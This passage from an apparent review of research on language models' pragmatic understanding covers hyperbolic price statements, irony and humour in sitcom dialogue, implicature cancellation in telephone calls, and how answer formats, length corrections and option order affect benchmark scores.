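$$L_1(s,a \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\sum_g P(g)\,S_1(u \mid s,a,g)$$

Suppose a kettle costs $10,000 one time in a thousand and $50 otherwise. One buyer in ten finds $50 too much, and everyone finds $10,000 too much. The speaker can name either price without any effort, and is equally likely to want to convey the price or only her feelings about it.

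A speaker who wants to convey the price states it truthfully. A speaker who only wants to convey her annoyance says "$10,000" 10/11 of the time, because a literal listener would then be sure that she is annoyed. A satisfied speaker with a $50 kettle never says "$10,000". For a listener who hears "$10,000", the weight of the $50 kettle is 0.999 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 10/11, or about 0.045. The weight of the $10,000 kettle is 0.001 × 1/2 × (1 + 10/11), or about 0.001. He concludes that there is only a 2 per cent chance that the kettle really cost $10,000, and that she certainly finds it too expensive. If he had assumed that she could only want to convey the price, he would have concluded that it cost $10,000.

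The full model also allows for speakers who want to give only a rough price, and it treats exact numbers as harder to say than round ones, which produces the halo. Its predictions correlated strongly with the judgements of 120 people about kettles, watches and laptops.

Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, gave the same scenarios to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and had them rate how likely each possible price was, given the stated one. All three leaned towards the literal price. Only Claude consistently rated exaggeration as more likely as the stated price rose. The models also interpreted round numbers more exactly than precise ones, which is the reverse of the halo effect. When the true price was revealed, people thought a speaker who exaggerated was more likely to find the item expensive than one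 who told the truth. GPT-4o-mini hardly distinguished the two, and Claude rated the truthful speaker as more likely to find the item expensive.

To find out which part of the inference went wrong, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested its components separately. They asked the models how likely various prices were and whether a buyer would find each one expensive. The models' estimates had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with people's. When the researchers put these estimates into the RSA formula, the results had a correlation of more than 0.9 with people's interpretations. But the models' direct answers had a correlation of at most 0.64 with the formula's results. So the models could estimate what kettles cost, but made poor use of those estimates when interpreting a remark.

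The researchers also asked the models how likely a speaker with a given goal was to name a given price. When the formula used these estimates too, its correlation with the human data fell to about 0.8. This suggests that the models' estimates of how speakers choose their words were less accurate than their estimates about prices. However, the formula had an advantage over the models' direct answers, because the researchers had fitted two of its values to the human data. One of these values evens out extreme probabilities, and Gemini's direct ratings were mostly at the two ends of the scale. Some of the gap between the formula and the direct answers could therefore come from poor calibration rather than poor reasoning.

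Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding one solved example to the prompt. In the example, Anne says that her toaster cost $1,000, and the solution went step by step through her possible goals and what toasters normally cost. Two shorter versions each kept only one of these parts. The table gives the correlation between the models' interpretations and people's.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
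| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No example | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example with goals and usual prices | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Example with goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example with usual prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| RSA formula with all of the model's own estimates | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The example helped, but the part about the speaker's goals helped least. A reminder that toasters don't normally cost $1,000 worked better by itself than the full RSA-style reasoning. The full version may have done worse because its example asked whether Anne found the toaster expensive, while the models had to estimate prices. But the example that covered only the speaker's goals asked about a price, and it helped even less. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the models had begun to reason about what the speaker wanted.

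People may not need to work out the speaker's goal here either. They could adapt to each remark by knowing how people tend to exaggerate. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the goals with four familiar ways of talking about a price: stating it exactly, overstating it, understating it and rounding it. The listener works out a meaning for each and averages them, weighted by how likely each way of talking is in that situation. This account matched people's readings about as well as the one with goals, or better.

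Newer models still take prices too literally. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the price experiment with 30 new participants. Their average answers accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the original participants' answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accounted for 39 per cent. In one item, which the researchers chose because models and people disagreed so strongly, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51. People gave that price a probability of about 19 per cent and spread the rest over figures such as $50, $500 and $1,001. Gemini gave it 100 per cent in every run, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80 per cent on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it at least 90 per cent in half of its runs and rated all the prices equally in the other half. Fred might have found a bargain, and people seldom say "$51" when they mean "about $500", so the literal reading isn't absurd. People seem to have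 trusted what they knew about laptops over what Fred said, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 seem to have done the reverse.

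## Does success on written test items carry over to real conversation?

Written test items usually contain what the reader needs and little else. In the irony item about the father in the car, the clue comes just before his remark and the question just after it. In real conversation, the clue may have come several minutes earlier, people interrupt themselves, and nobody points out which remarks have an implied meaning. A model that does well on written items might therefore do worse on dialogue that nobody wrote as a test. Two studies from 2026 compared the two kinds of material, one using television comedy and the other telephone calls.

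### From short stories to sitcoms

Cao and colleagues built PILAPS in English and Mandarin Chinese, with 943 multiple-choice items in each language. Most of the English items came from PragMega and the old yes-or-no test, and they adapted the names, idioms and cultural references for the Chinese versions. They also wrote 60 new items per language about humour, irony and flouted maxims, using dialogue from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese comedy *My Own Swordsman*. They shortened the lead-up to each line and changed the characters' names but kept the wording of the dialogue.

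In one item, Alex suggests a massage for Ben's stiff neck, and Ben replies that he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing oil over him. The right answer is that he hates the idea. In another, Mark says he is ready to go home, Tom says he has only just arrived, and Mark calls this perfect timing, meaning Tom can take him home. For the humour items, the right answer is the punchline from the original script. In one, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend and asks what the bright side is, and his friend replies that Comic-Con, a comics convention, is only nine months away.

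The table gives the average accuracy for humour, irony and maxims together, with plain prompts.

| | English, constructed | English, television | Chinese, constructed | Chinese, television |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 87% | 96% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 71% | 85% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 51% | 75% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 41% | 54% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 39% | 58% | 38% |
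| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 41% | 50% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 35% | 34% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Native speakers | Not tested | 77% | Not tested | 83% |

Every model's average was lower on the television items in both languages, although a few single-task scores rose. Cao and colleagues suggest that models have trouble combining information from several turns and recognizing social cues. They point out that most models also scored below native speakers, so the items can't simply have been too hard for everyone.

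That argument doesn't apply to the strongest model. In English, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than native speakers on humour (78 to 66 per cent), irony (95 to 85) and maxims (87 to 79). In Chinese, it scored higher on humour (85 to 66.5) and irony (95 to 90), and a point lower on maxims (90 to 91). Native speakers didn't take the constructed items in this study, so we can't tell how far their scores would have fallen. Gemini's score fell by 12 points in English and was still higher than theirs, which suggests that the television items are harder for everyone or have less clear answers. The second is likely for humour. People disagreed with the scriptwriters a third of the time, but they may have preferred a different punchline without misunderstanding anyone.

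The models may also have seen some of the material in training. The PragMega items had been public for years, so part of the drop could come from inflated scores on those constructed items. But transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are online too, and a model that had memorised them would have an advantage on the humour items, where the right answer is the next line of the script. Changing the names makes such a line harder to recognise but doesn't rule out recognition.

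The test language made a large difference for some models. Over all the tasks, the three Llama models scored between 11 and 15 points lower in Chinese than in English, while the four models from Chinese developers scored up to 5 points higher. Cao and colleagues describe this as a difference between models of English and Chinese origin, but the drop in Chinese is specific to Llama, since Gemini, which they count as English-origin, scored nearly the same in both languages. They mention that only about 8 per cent of Llama 3's training data was multilingual.

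At least one earlier model had also done well on scripted dialogue. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) used 200 items from *My Own Swordsman*. In one of them, Wei complains that her parents nag her at home and lets slip that she sneaked out. When her friend picks up on this, Wei claims she meant "skated out", which sounds and looks the same in Chinese. GPT-4, which the researchers tested in November 2023, chose the right interpretation for 94 per cent of the items. Ten native speakers, who answered 32 of the items, averaged 93 per cent. GPT-3.5-turbo got 55 per cent, and text-davinci-002 got 24 per cent, about the same as guessing.

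Yue and colleagues also asked five of the models to explain what the speakers meant, and had people rate the explanations. CausalLM, a model with 14 billion parameters, had chosen the right option 78.5 per cent of the time, but raters found its explanations no more reasonable than those of a model that had scored 41.5 per cent. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions about dialogue therefore may not be able to say what a speaker meant without a list of options. PILAPS doesn't test this, because it has only multiple-choice items.

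### Are the mistakes more literal?

Cao and colleagues also compared the wrong answers that people and models gave to the television items. In all six comparisons, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's.

| Share of errors that were literal | Eight models | Native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English humour | 38% | 21% |
| English irony | 54% | 45% |
| English maxims | 65% | 60% |
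| Chinese humour | 30% | 12% |
| Chinese irony | 76% | 15% |
| Chinese maxims | 36% | 17% |

The largest gap, on Chinese irony, is based on very little human data. Ten people answered 20 items and made 20 mistakes in total, three of which were literal.

The column for the models mostly reflects the weaker ones, which made most of the errors. Gemini, the strongest model, made only 42 of nearly 1,500. Averaged over the three tasks, literal readings made up 47 per cent of Gemini's errors in English and 17 per cent in Chinese, compared with 42 and 15 per cent of human errors. Gemini's percentages are uncertain because they are based on so few errors, but they don't suggest that it takes speakers more literally than people do.

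### Three kinds of prompt

Cao and colleagues tried two ways of prompting the models to reason before answering. With step-by-step prompts, the model first reasoned about the item in general terms. With theory-of-mind prompts, which other researchers have also tried, it first described what the speaker really thought, wanted or intended. Cao and colleagues then gave the model its own notes along with the question. They used three wordings of each kind of prompt and averaged the results.

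Each cell in the table shows the combined accuracy of all eight models, followed in brackets by the share of their errors that were literal.

| Items | Plain | Step-by-step | Theory-of-mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, constructed | 73% (79%) | 75% (80%) | 76% (73%) |
| English, television | 50% (52%) | 48% (55%) | 53% (51%) |
| Chinese, constructed | 69% (66%) | 68% (67%) | 71% (60%) |
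| Chinese, television | 48% (47%) | 49% (51%) | 54% (46%) |

Theory-of-mind prompts raised accuracy by a few points in every setting. The gain was slightly larger on television dialogue, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Step-by-step prompts helped most on the yes-or-no items, raising accuracy by nearly 6 points in English and more than 3 in Chinese. The effect of prompting also depended on the model. Across all the tasks, theory-of-mind prompts raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 67 to 71 per cent in English and from 54 to 61 per cent in Chinese. They lowered Gemini's score by one to two points in both languages, and step-by-step prompts also lowered it slightly.

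Models chose the literal option, which is wrong in these items, less often with theory-of-mind prompts and more often with step-by-step ones. The theory-of-mind prompts may have led the models to consider the speaker, but asking for someone's "true" intention also hints that the obvious reading is wrong. The wording that worked best strengthened this hint by asking what the speaker thought or wanted *beyond* the literal meaning. On the constructed items, many of the errors also moved from the literal option to other wrong ones, so the prompt steered some models away from the literal answer without leading them to the right one.

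None of these scores measures how the newer models perform in normal use, because Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the built-in reasoning of Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to isolate the effect of the prompts. The human participants, all students at Cambridge, had similar instructions to go with their first natural interpretation, so they too might have done better with more thought.

### From the sitcom to the telephone

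Television dialogue is still scripted. Its writers make sure the audience can follow every joke, and characters rarely lose their train of thought unless the plot requires it. Recordings of natural conversation with the right labels are scarce. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), a study of how models detect sarcasm in speech, also uses television dialogue, and its authors know of no comparable collection of everyday conversation.

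*Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first theory of mind test made from spontaneous spoken conversation. The researchers used four telephone calls in which they had already marked what each speaker believed and took to be common ground. In one call, a speaker asks whether the other has stopped smoking, and the other says she hasn't. The test asks what each speaker now believes, what each believes the other believes, and so on up to three levels. On questions from one of the calls, GPT-4 got 63 per cent right, where guessing would give about 50. Two graduate students got 80 per cent on a sample of 60 questions.

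The questions are hard in themselves, so the 17-point gap is not clear evidence that models find natural talk hard. Many of the questions involve a belief about another belief, plus a negation, such as the belief that somebody is *not* smoking. Someone who understood the call perfectly could still be confused by the question.

More recent models do well on simpler questions about natural dialogue. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts at persuasion. Most models correctly answered at least 80 per cent of the questions about a speaker's beliefs, wishes, feelings and intentions. They did far worse when they saw only a description of the speaker's state of mind and had to pick the matching continuation of the conversation from four options. Most scored around or below the 25 per cent expected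 from guessing, though Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83 per cent. A listener in a real conversation would also have heard the earlier dialogue, and the models' accuracy rose when they were given more of it.

### Taking back what a speaker implied

ImplicatureX, the test set in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, allows a more direct comparison of constructed and natural conversation. It contains 271 implicatures, each with a later remark that cancels it. Of these, 144 come from short exchanges in existing tests, and the researchers wrote their cancellations. Another 50 come from real telephone calls, in which one of the speakers cancelled the implicature. The rest are 46 uses of "some" from telephone calls and 31 passages from newspaper articles.

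In one short exchange, Bo asks whether Aya needs help with anything. She says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. If she adds that Cai must have got around to it by now, Bo no longer has a reason to go. In one telephone call, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that they play golf near home. A later remark that the house is taking up their time makes this less likely.

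The researchers showed each model an interpretation, $b$, and asked whether it was true or false. Let $P(b \mid u)$ be the probability of "true" after the remark $u$, counting only those two answers, and let $u^{\times}$ be the cancelling remark. A model recognised an implicature if

$$P(b \mid u) > 0.5$$

It passed the belief-update test if it recognised the implicature and then lowered its probability:

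$$P(b \mid u, u^{\times}) < P(b \mid u)$$

The probability didn't have to fall below 0.5, because a cancellation may only weaken an implicature.

| | Recognition, constructed | Recognition, telephone | Belief update, constructed | Belief update, telephone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81% | 44% | 76% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 77% | 42% | 76% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 60% | 66% | 36% |
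| Gemma 3 4B | 71% | 70% | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen 3 4B, without thinking | 59% | 78% | 54% | 48% |
| People | 91% | 78% | 90% | 72% |

The study's main comparison includes only the largest and newest model of each family. Their best recognition scores were 81 per cent on constructed exchanges and 60 per cent on telephone calls, and their best belief-update scores were 76 and 40 per cent. These scores suggest that models fall well short of people, especially on natural conversation. But the two small models in the table did better on the telephone calls than any of the large ones, and Qwen 3 4B recognised as many implicatures as people did. A model with 4 billion parameters is unlikely to follow telephone calls better than GPT-5.4, so the score probably measures something besides understanding.

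In the telephone calls, the models failed more often to recognise an implicature than to update after the speaker cancelled it. Qwen 3 32B Thinking recognised 21 of the 50 implicatures, and lowered its probability for 20 of those after the cancelling remark. GPT-5.4 Thinking recognised 22 and updated 17 of those. People recognised 39 and updated 36.

### A stricter test for models than for people

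The low recognition scores may partly come from the true-or-false question format. Living close to a golf course doesn't prove that anyone plays on it, so a cautious model might answer "false" even if it had understood the hint. People instead rated how likely each interpretation was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared each rating with that person's own average, and credited people with recognising an implicature if its average relative rating was above zero.

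It is much easier for people to pass, because their ratings are compared with their own average, while a model's probabilities are compared with 0.5. Half of the test items each person saw included the cancelling remark, which lowered their average. Someone who rated every implicature 3 and every cancelled one 1 would average 2 and pass every time, even though 3 is below the middle of the scale. A model that gave the same interpretations probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 would fail every time because 0.4 is less than 0.5, even though it also lowered its estimate when the speaker cancelled the implicature.

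The scoring also put the GPT models at a disadvantage. For models with downloadable weights, the researchers could read the exact probabilities, and any drop, however small, counted as a pass. For the GPT models, they asked each question ten times and used the share of "true" answers. If GPT-5.4 had said "false" all ten times before the cancellation, its share could not fall, so it failed the item automatically. This probably explains why GPT-5.4 Thinking passed only half of the telephone items even when the speaker explicitly denied the implicature, since a model that handles the other tasks in this field so well is unlikely to have trouble with a plain denial.

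The researchers also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. After an irrelevant remark, GPT-5.4 Thinking kept its answer on 96 per cent of the telephone items, but after a remark that supported the implicature, it became more confident on only 32 per cent. This comparison has the same problem, because the model only had to stay on the same side of 0.5 to keep its answer, but could not become more confident on items where it had already said "true" ten times out of ten.

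### Right answers without the conversation

A more serious problem for the recognition scores is that "true" was always the right answer. A model could score 100 per cent by agreeing with every interpretation. The smallest Qwen 3 model, with its thinking mode off, rejected every interpretation on all four kinds of item and scored zero. Random guessing is therefore not a useful standard, although the researchers describe several models as doing worse than random on the telephone calls.

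To see how much the conversation mattered, the researchers showed the models only the interpretation and asked them to judge from prior knowledge whether it was true. Two large models still had perfect scores on the "some" sentences.

| | Constructed, interpretation only | Constructed, with conversation | Telephone, interpretation only | Telephone, with conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
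| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 71% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 76% | 77% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen 3 4B, without thinking | 91% | 59% | 58% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 44% | 81% | 20% | 44% |

Gemma and Llama did better without the conversation than with it. Gemma's high score on the telephone calls is therefore weak evidence that it understood them, since it tended to accept whatever interpretation it saw. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower, but the conversation raised its score by 24 points on the telephone calls and 37 on the constructed exchanges. These gains are better evidence that a model used what the speakers said, though GPT-5.4 gained less from the natural conversations. Qwen 3 4B gained 20 points from the conversation on the telephone calls but lost 32 on the constructed exchanges, which is hard to explain as skill at understanding speakers. The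 question was worded slightly differently in the two versions, so small changes don't mean much.

### When nobody implied anything

People's interpretations of natural talk are also less predictable than textbook examples suggest. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, collected 1,363 uses of "some" from telephone calls and asked 243 people to compare each with a version that said "some, but not all". If the speaker had already implied "not all", the added words should hardly change the meaning. On a scale from 1 (very different) to 7 (the same), the average rating was 3.9, and fewer than half of the ratings were above the midpoint. "I like some country music" scored 6.9, but "That would take some planning" scored 1.4, since "some planning" doesn't imply "not all planning".

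The "some" items in ImplicatureX come from Degen's collection, yet people recognised the implicature in every one of them. The researchers had chosen sentences as examples of the inference, and trained linguists helped to replace or remove implausible ones. A test with an answer key needs clear cases, but a listener on the telephone also hears many sentences like the one about planning and has to know when not to draw the inference. A model that always infers "not all" from "some" would do very well on these ImplicatureX items but misinterpret a large share of the uses of "some" in the calls they came from.

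## How much of a score comes from the form of the test?

GPT-4 often failed the story about the new curtains, but it got a perfect score when researchers reworded the question. Changing the format can have the same effect, because presenting the same remark differently means measuring a different probability. For example, there are at least five ways to test whether a model understands that Barb isn't going to the party.

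| Method | What the model reads | What counts as its answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer text | The exchange and a question | The interpretation whose full wording gets the highest probability |
| Label | The exchange, a question and a numbered list of interpretations | The number with the highest probability |
| Hybrid | The same list without numbers | The interpretation whose full wording gets the highest probability |
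| Written answer | The exchange and a question | What the model writes, as graded by a person or a program |
| Reply | The exchange only | The next line of the conversation, which should fit what Barb meant |

The answer-text method measures the probability of an interpretation's exact wording, without showing the model the other interpretations. "She is not going" can therefore lose probability to "She can't make it", which means the same. Numbered options avoid this problem, but the model then has to connect "2" with the second sentence on the list. Researchers who score labels usually look only at the first token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a model is about to write "The answer is 2", it gives most of its probability to "The", so the comparison between "1" and "2" uses only the remaining probability. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study which found that when a model's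 written answer and its first-token probabilities disagreed, the written answer was more stable when the options were reordered.

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, tried several methods on the PragMega items. They used answer text, labels and written answers, had models rate each option on a five-point scale, and compared each option's embedding (the numbers a model uses to represent text) with the story's. They tested text-davinci-002, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Flan-T5 with 3 billion.

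For text-davinci-002, the best method changed from one phenomenon to the next. Labels worked best overall for three of the models, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did best when it wrote its own answers. Its score with that method was the highest of any model with any method. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. Ratings had no clear advantage, even though the researchers reported only the best of four rating scales for each model.

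These models are now old, and OpenAI has withdrawn two of them. But the study is also a warning about researchers' freedom to choose among methods. Someone who tries five methods and reports the best one will tend to overstate what a model can do, and someone who wants to show a weakness can report the worst one.

### Long answers and short ones

Scoring the answer text raises a further problem, because the interpretations usually differ in length. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

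$$\ell = \sum_j \log P(\text{token}_j \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})$$

Probabilities below 1 have negative logarithms, so every added token lowers an answer's total log probability. In the invented example below, option A is the right interpretation of "I have to work" and option B is a literal one.

| | A: "She is not going" | B: "She wants Alan to know what her plans are today" | Winner |
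| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tokens | 4 | 10 | |
| Total log-probability | −6 | −10 | A |
| Average per token | −1.5 | −1.0 | B |
| Log-probability without the conversation | −8 | −11 | |
| Gain from the conversation | +2 | +1 | A |

The model passes if answers are scored by the total, which makes A about 55 times as probable as B, but it fails if they are scored by the average, because B then scores higher. Averaging corrects the penalty on long answers but can favour them too much, because the last words of a long sentence are often easy to predict. The bottom row shows another correction, which subtracts the log-probability that each answer would have had without the conversation. This removes the advantage of sentences that are common everywhere, but the result depends on the values subtracted. If they had been −7 for A and −13 for B, B would have scored higher here too.

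None of these scores is right in general. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, found no significant difference between accuracy with and without a correction for length when the answers were of similar length. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the problem by writing answers of similar length. Ruis and colleagues did so by comparing two sentences that differed only in "yes" or "no".

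Several such choices together can change which model looks best. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six small Norwegian models in two ways. One method used answer texts without a length correction and counted correct answers. The other used lettered options, divided by length and scored the probability of the correct answer. The methods also combined results across tasks differently. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models (Kendall's τ = −0.6), and the model that came first in one came last in the other.

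### The order of the options

As in the PragMega tests, averaging over different orders of the options can cancel out a habit of answering "1". Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did this for pairs of sentences. Let $p_1$ be the prompt that lists sentence A first and $p_2$ the prompt that lists it second. The model's preference for A is

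$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{"1"} \mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"} \mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{"2"} \mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"} \mid p_2)}\right]$$

Suppose the first term is 2 and the second is −1. The model then answers "1" both times, picking A once and B once. But it favours "1" more strongly when "1" stands for A, so the formula gives a preference for A of 0.5. The habit of answering "1", which has a strength of 1.5, cancels out.

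The order of the answer options used to affect scores greatly. According to *Bits or permutations?*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found in 2023 that reordering the options changed accuracy by roughly 13 to 75 per cent, depending on the test. The effect is much smaller in strong recent models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test, shuffling the options changed the outcome on 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of items for leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and on 25 to 30 per cent for small models.

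The small models' total scores hardly moved, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A stable average can therefore hide many changes in individual answers. This matters for pragmatic tests, where a phenomenon may have only 20 items and researchers often draw conclusions from particular mistakes. Even the best models still show some bias. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol chose the last option somewhat too rarely on multiple-choice questions about videos.

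### A question or a natural continuation

Researchers can also test a model without asking it a question, by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. Or they can quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) calls the second method metalinguistic, because the model has to make a judgement about language as well as use it.

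"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" compared reading a model's word probabilities directly with asking it questions in a prompt. It tested three Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), and identify grammatical sentences, shown either one at a time or in pairs. Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The less a prompt resembled ordinary word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the direct probabilities.

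Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompt can't prove that a model lacks the knowledge it tests. They suggest applying to models the distinction linguists make for people between competence (what someone knows about the language) and performance (what they do with it on a given occasion). Roni Katzir had rejected this defence of models, arguing that more time can help a person recover from a mistake but can't help a language model, so a model's mistakes show what it doesn't know. That argument is weaker now that many models write out their reasoning before they answer.

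Newer results have reversed part of the finding. Song and colleagues tested 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters on grammar. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested by direct probability, and larger ones did better when asked. The two methods often disagreed about individual items, with a Cohen's κ of only about 0.25 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). If each method found the right answer for 90 per cent of items, a κ of 0.25 would mean that a model passed, by one method, about two thirds of the items it failed by the other.

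Neither study tested pragmatics. When Cho made the same comparison for scalar implicature, direct probabilities gave lower scores than prompts for nearly all models. The correlation between the two methods never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes negative. The extra length of the "not" sentences probably explains some of this, but direct probability may also be a poor measure of implicature. People write grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, so a high probability is a natural sign of grammatical knowledge. But someone who has said "The movie is good" seldom needs to add "The movie is not excellent", because the listener can already infer it. A model could therefore give the second sentence a low probability even if it handles the implicature correctly.

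Next-word probabilities don't reveal some interpretations. If a sentence mentions John and Bill and continues with "he", the probability of "he" doesn't show which man the model takes it to mean. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) therefore had to ask the models directly whom the pronoun referred to.

### When the format hides a skill

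Psychologists face a similar problem with young children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or forget part of the story. Psychologists call difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested auxiliary task demands. A test with fewer of these demands isn't always easier. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the sums themselves harder, while putting each sum in a long story adds an auxiliary demand because the child must also read the story.

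Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands hurt weaker models most. Their 13 models had 1 to 70 billion parameters and no training beyond the initial training on text. Two of the four tasks compared written answers with a forced choice. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The model had to either write the coat's price, $1.50, or just give "$1.50" a higher probability than the tempting wrong answer. The other two tasks compared asking the model about words and sentences with directly measuring the probabilities it gave them.

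Models generally did better in the version with fewer demands, and in three of the four tasks this advantage was significantly smaller for larger models. It also shrank during the training of one model, OLMo 7B. But in the Pythia models, which were trained on much less text, the gap was about the same at every size.

Some of the jump in PragMega accuracy at around a billion parameters may come from models learning how multiple choice works. Hu, Floyd and colleagues scored option numbers, so a small model had to cope with a numbered list before its grasp of irony could affect its score. Qian and colleagues found lettered options the least informative format for models with 2 billion parameters, but much more useful for models with 7 to 9 billion. Further tests would have to show how much of the jump this explains, since two of the three models that scored no better than chance had already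 been trained to follow instructions.

A forced choice doesn't always raise scores, though. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did best on the PragMega items when it wrote its own answers. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

### When the options give the answer away

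Answer options can also make a model look better than it is. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models could often pick the right option on popular tests without seeing the question. Similarly, in the previous section, Gemma accepted more of the right interpretations without the conversation than with it.

The PragMega item about investors shows how this could happen in a test of pragmatics. Its wrong options include the one about hired squirrels, one saying that Bob is allergic to nuts, and one saying that investors enjoy picking nuts as much as squirrels do. The right answer, about buying stocks, is the most sensible statement on the list, so a reader could choose it without knowing that anyone had used a metaphor. When Hu, Floyd and colleagues removed the stories, they left the speaker's remark in place, so their results don't show how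 often models could choose correctly from the options alone.

If the content of an option reveals that it is the right answer, shuffling the options does not solve the problem. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test in which models saw only the four options of legal exam questions. The researchers moved the right answer through all four positions, and the average score stayed within about two percentage points of the score for the original order. Researchers have to test for this problem by showing models the options alone, and then rewrite the options that stand out.

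### Judging models by their replies

In conversation, listeners show whether they understood a remark by replying to it, not by choosing from a list of interpretations. Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *Is the Pope Catholic?*. They had five open models write the listener's next line in the PragMega stories for indirect speech, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor.

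To score the replies, the researchers had GPT-4 write two short dialogues for each story. The listener responds to the real meaning, stated outright, in one dialogue and to the literal misreading in the other. GPT-4 then judged which of the two responses the model's reply resembled more. When nine students judged the replies of one model, Mistral-Instruct, they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 77 per cent of the time.

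In a study by Yerukola and colleagues, the models averaged 50 to 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They did best on indirect requests and worse than chance when a speaker flouted a maxim. The same models were better at recognising what such a speaker meant when the test was multiple choice. The researchers conclude that a model can detect an intention and still fail to act on it.

The researchers' best evidence comes from a version of the test in which the prompt gave the model the speaker's meaning and the type of non-literal language. Mistral-Instruct then scored 75 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when it had to work out the intention before replying. Missing the intention was evidently part of the problem. But a quarter of the replies were still marked wrong when the model was given the intention, so the rest of the problem lies in writing the reply or in how the researchers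 scored it.

The scoring seems doubtful for some items. In one, Annie asks Kelly how many books she plans to read over the summer, and Kelly says that she has a list of a million. "That sounds like a great plan" counts as a good reply, and "That's quite an ambitious reading list" counts as a literal misreading, but a friend who understood the exaggeration might say either. Replies to flouted maxims are even harder to score. When someone avoids talking about a bad date by remarking on the pleasant day, a tactful listener goes along with it and talks about the weather, but so does someone who missed the hint. The below-chance score could therefore partly reflect tactful replies, although models of this size probably missed many hints too.

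Asking for an explanation avoids this ambiguity without bringing back the options. For *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), researchers had models explain in their own words what speakers intended, then scored the explanations out of ten and compared them in pairs. Grading explanations takes more work than counting labels, but *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* recommends giving part of the grading to a language model, which only has to decide whether an answer matches a reference. Grading this way changed the ranking of several models. When the language model had no reference answer, its grades agreed poorly with people's.

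Explaining a remark and responding to it are different skills. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), many models were much better at judging whether language suited the situation than at producing suitable language.

### What a fair comparison with people requires

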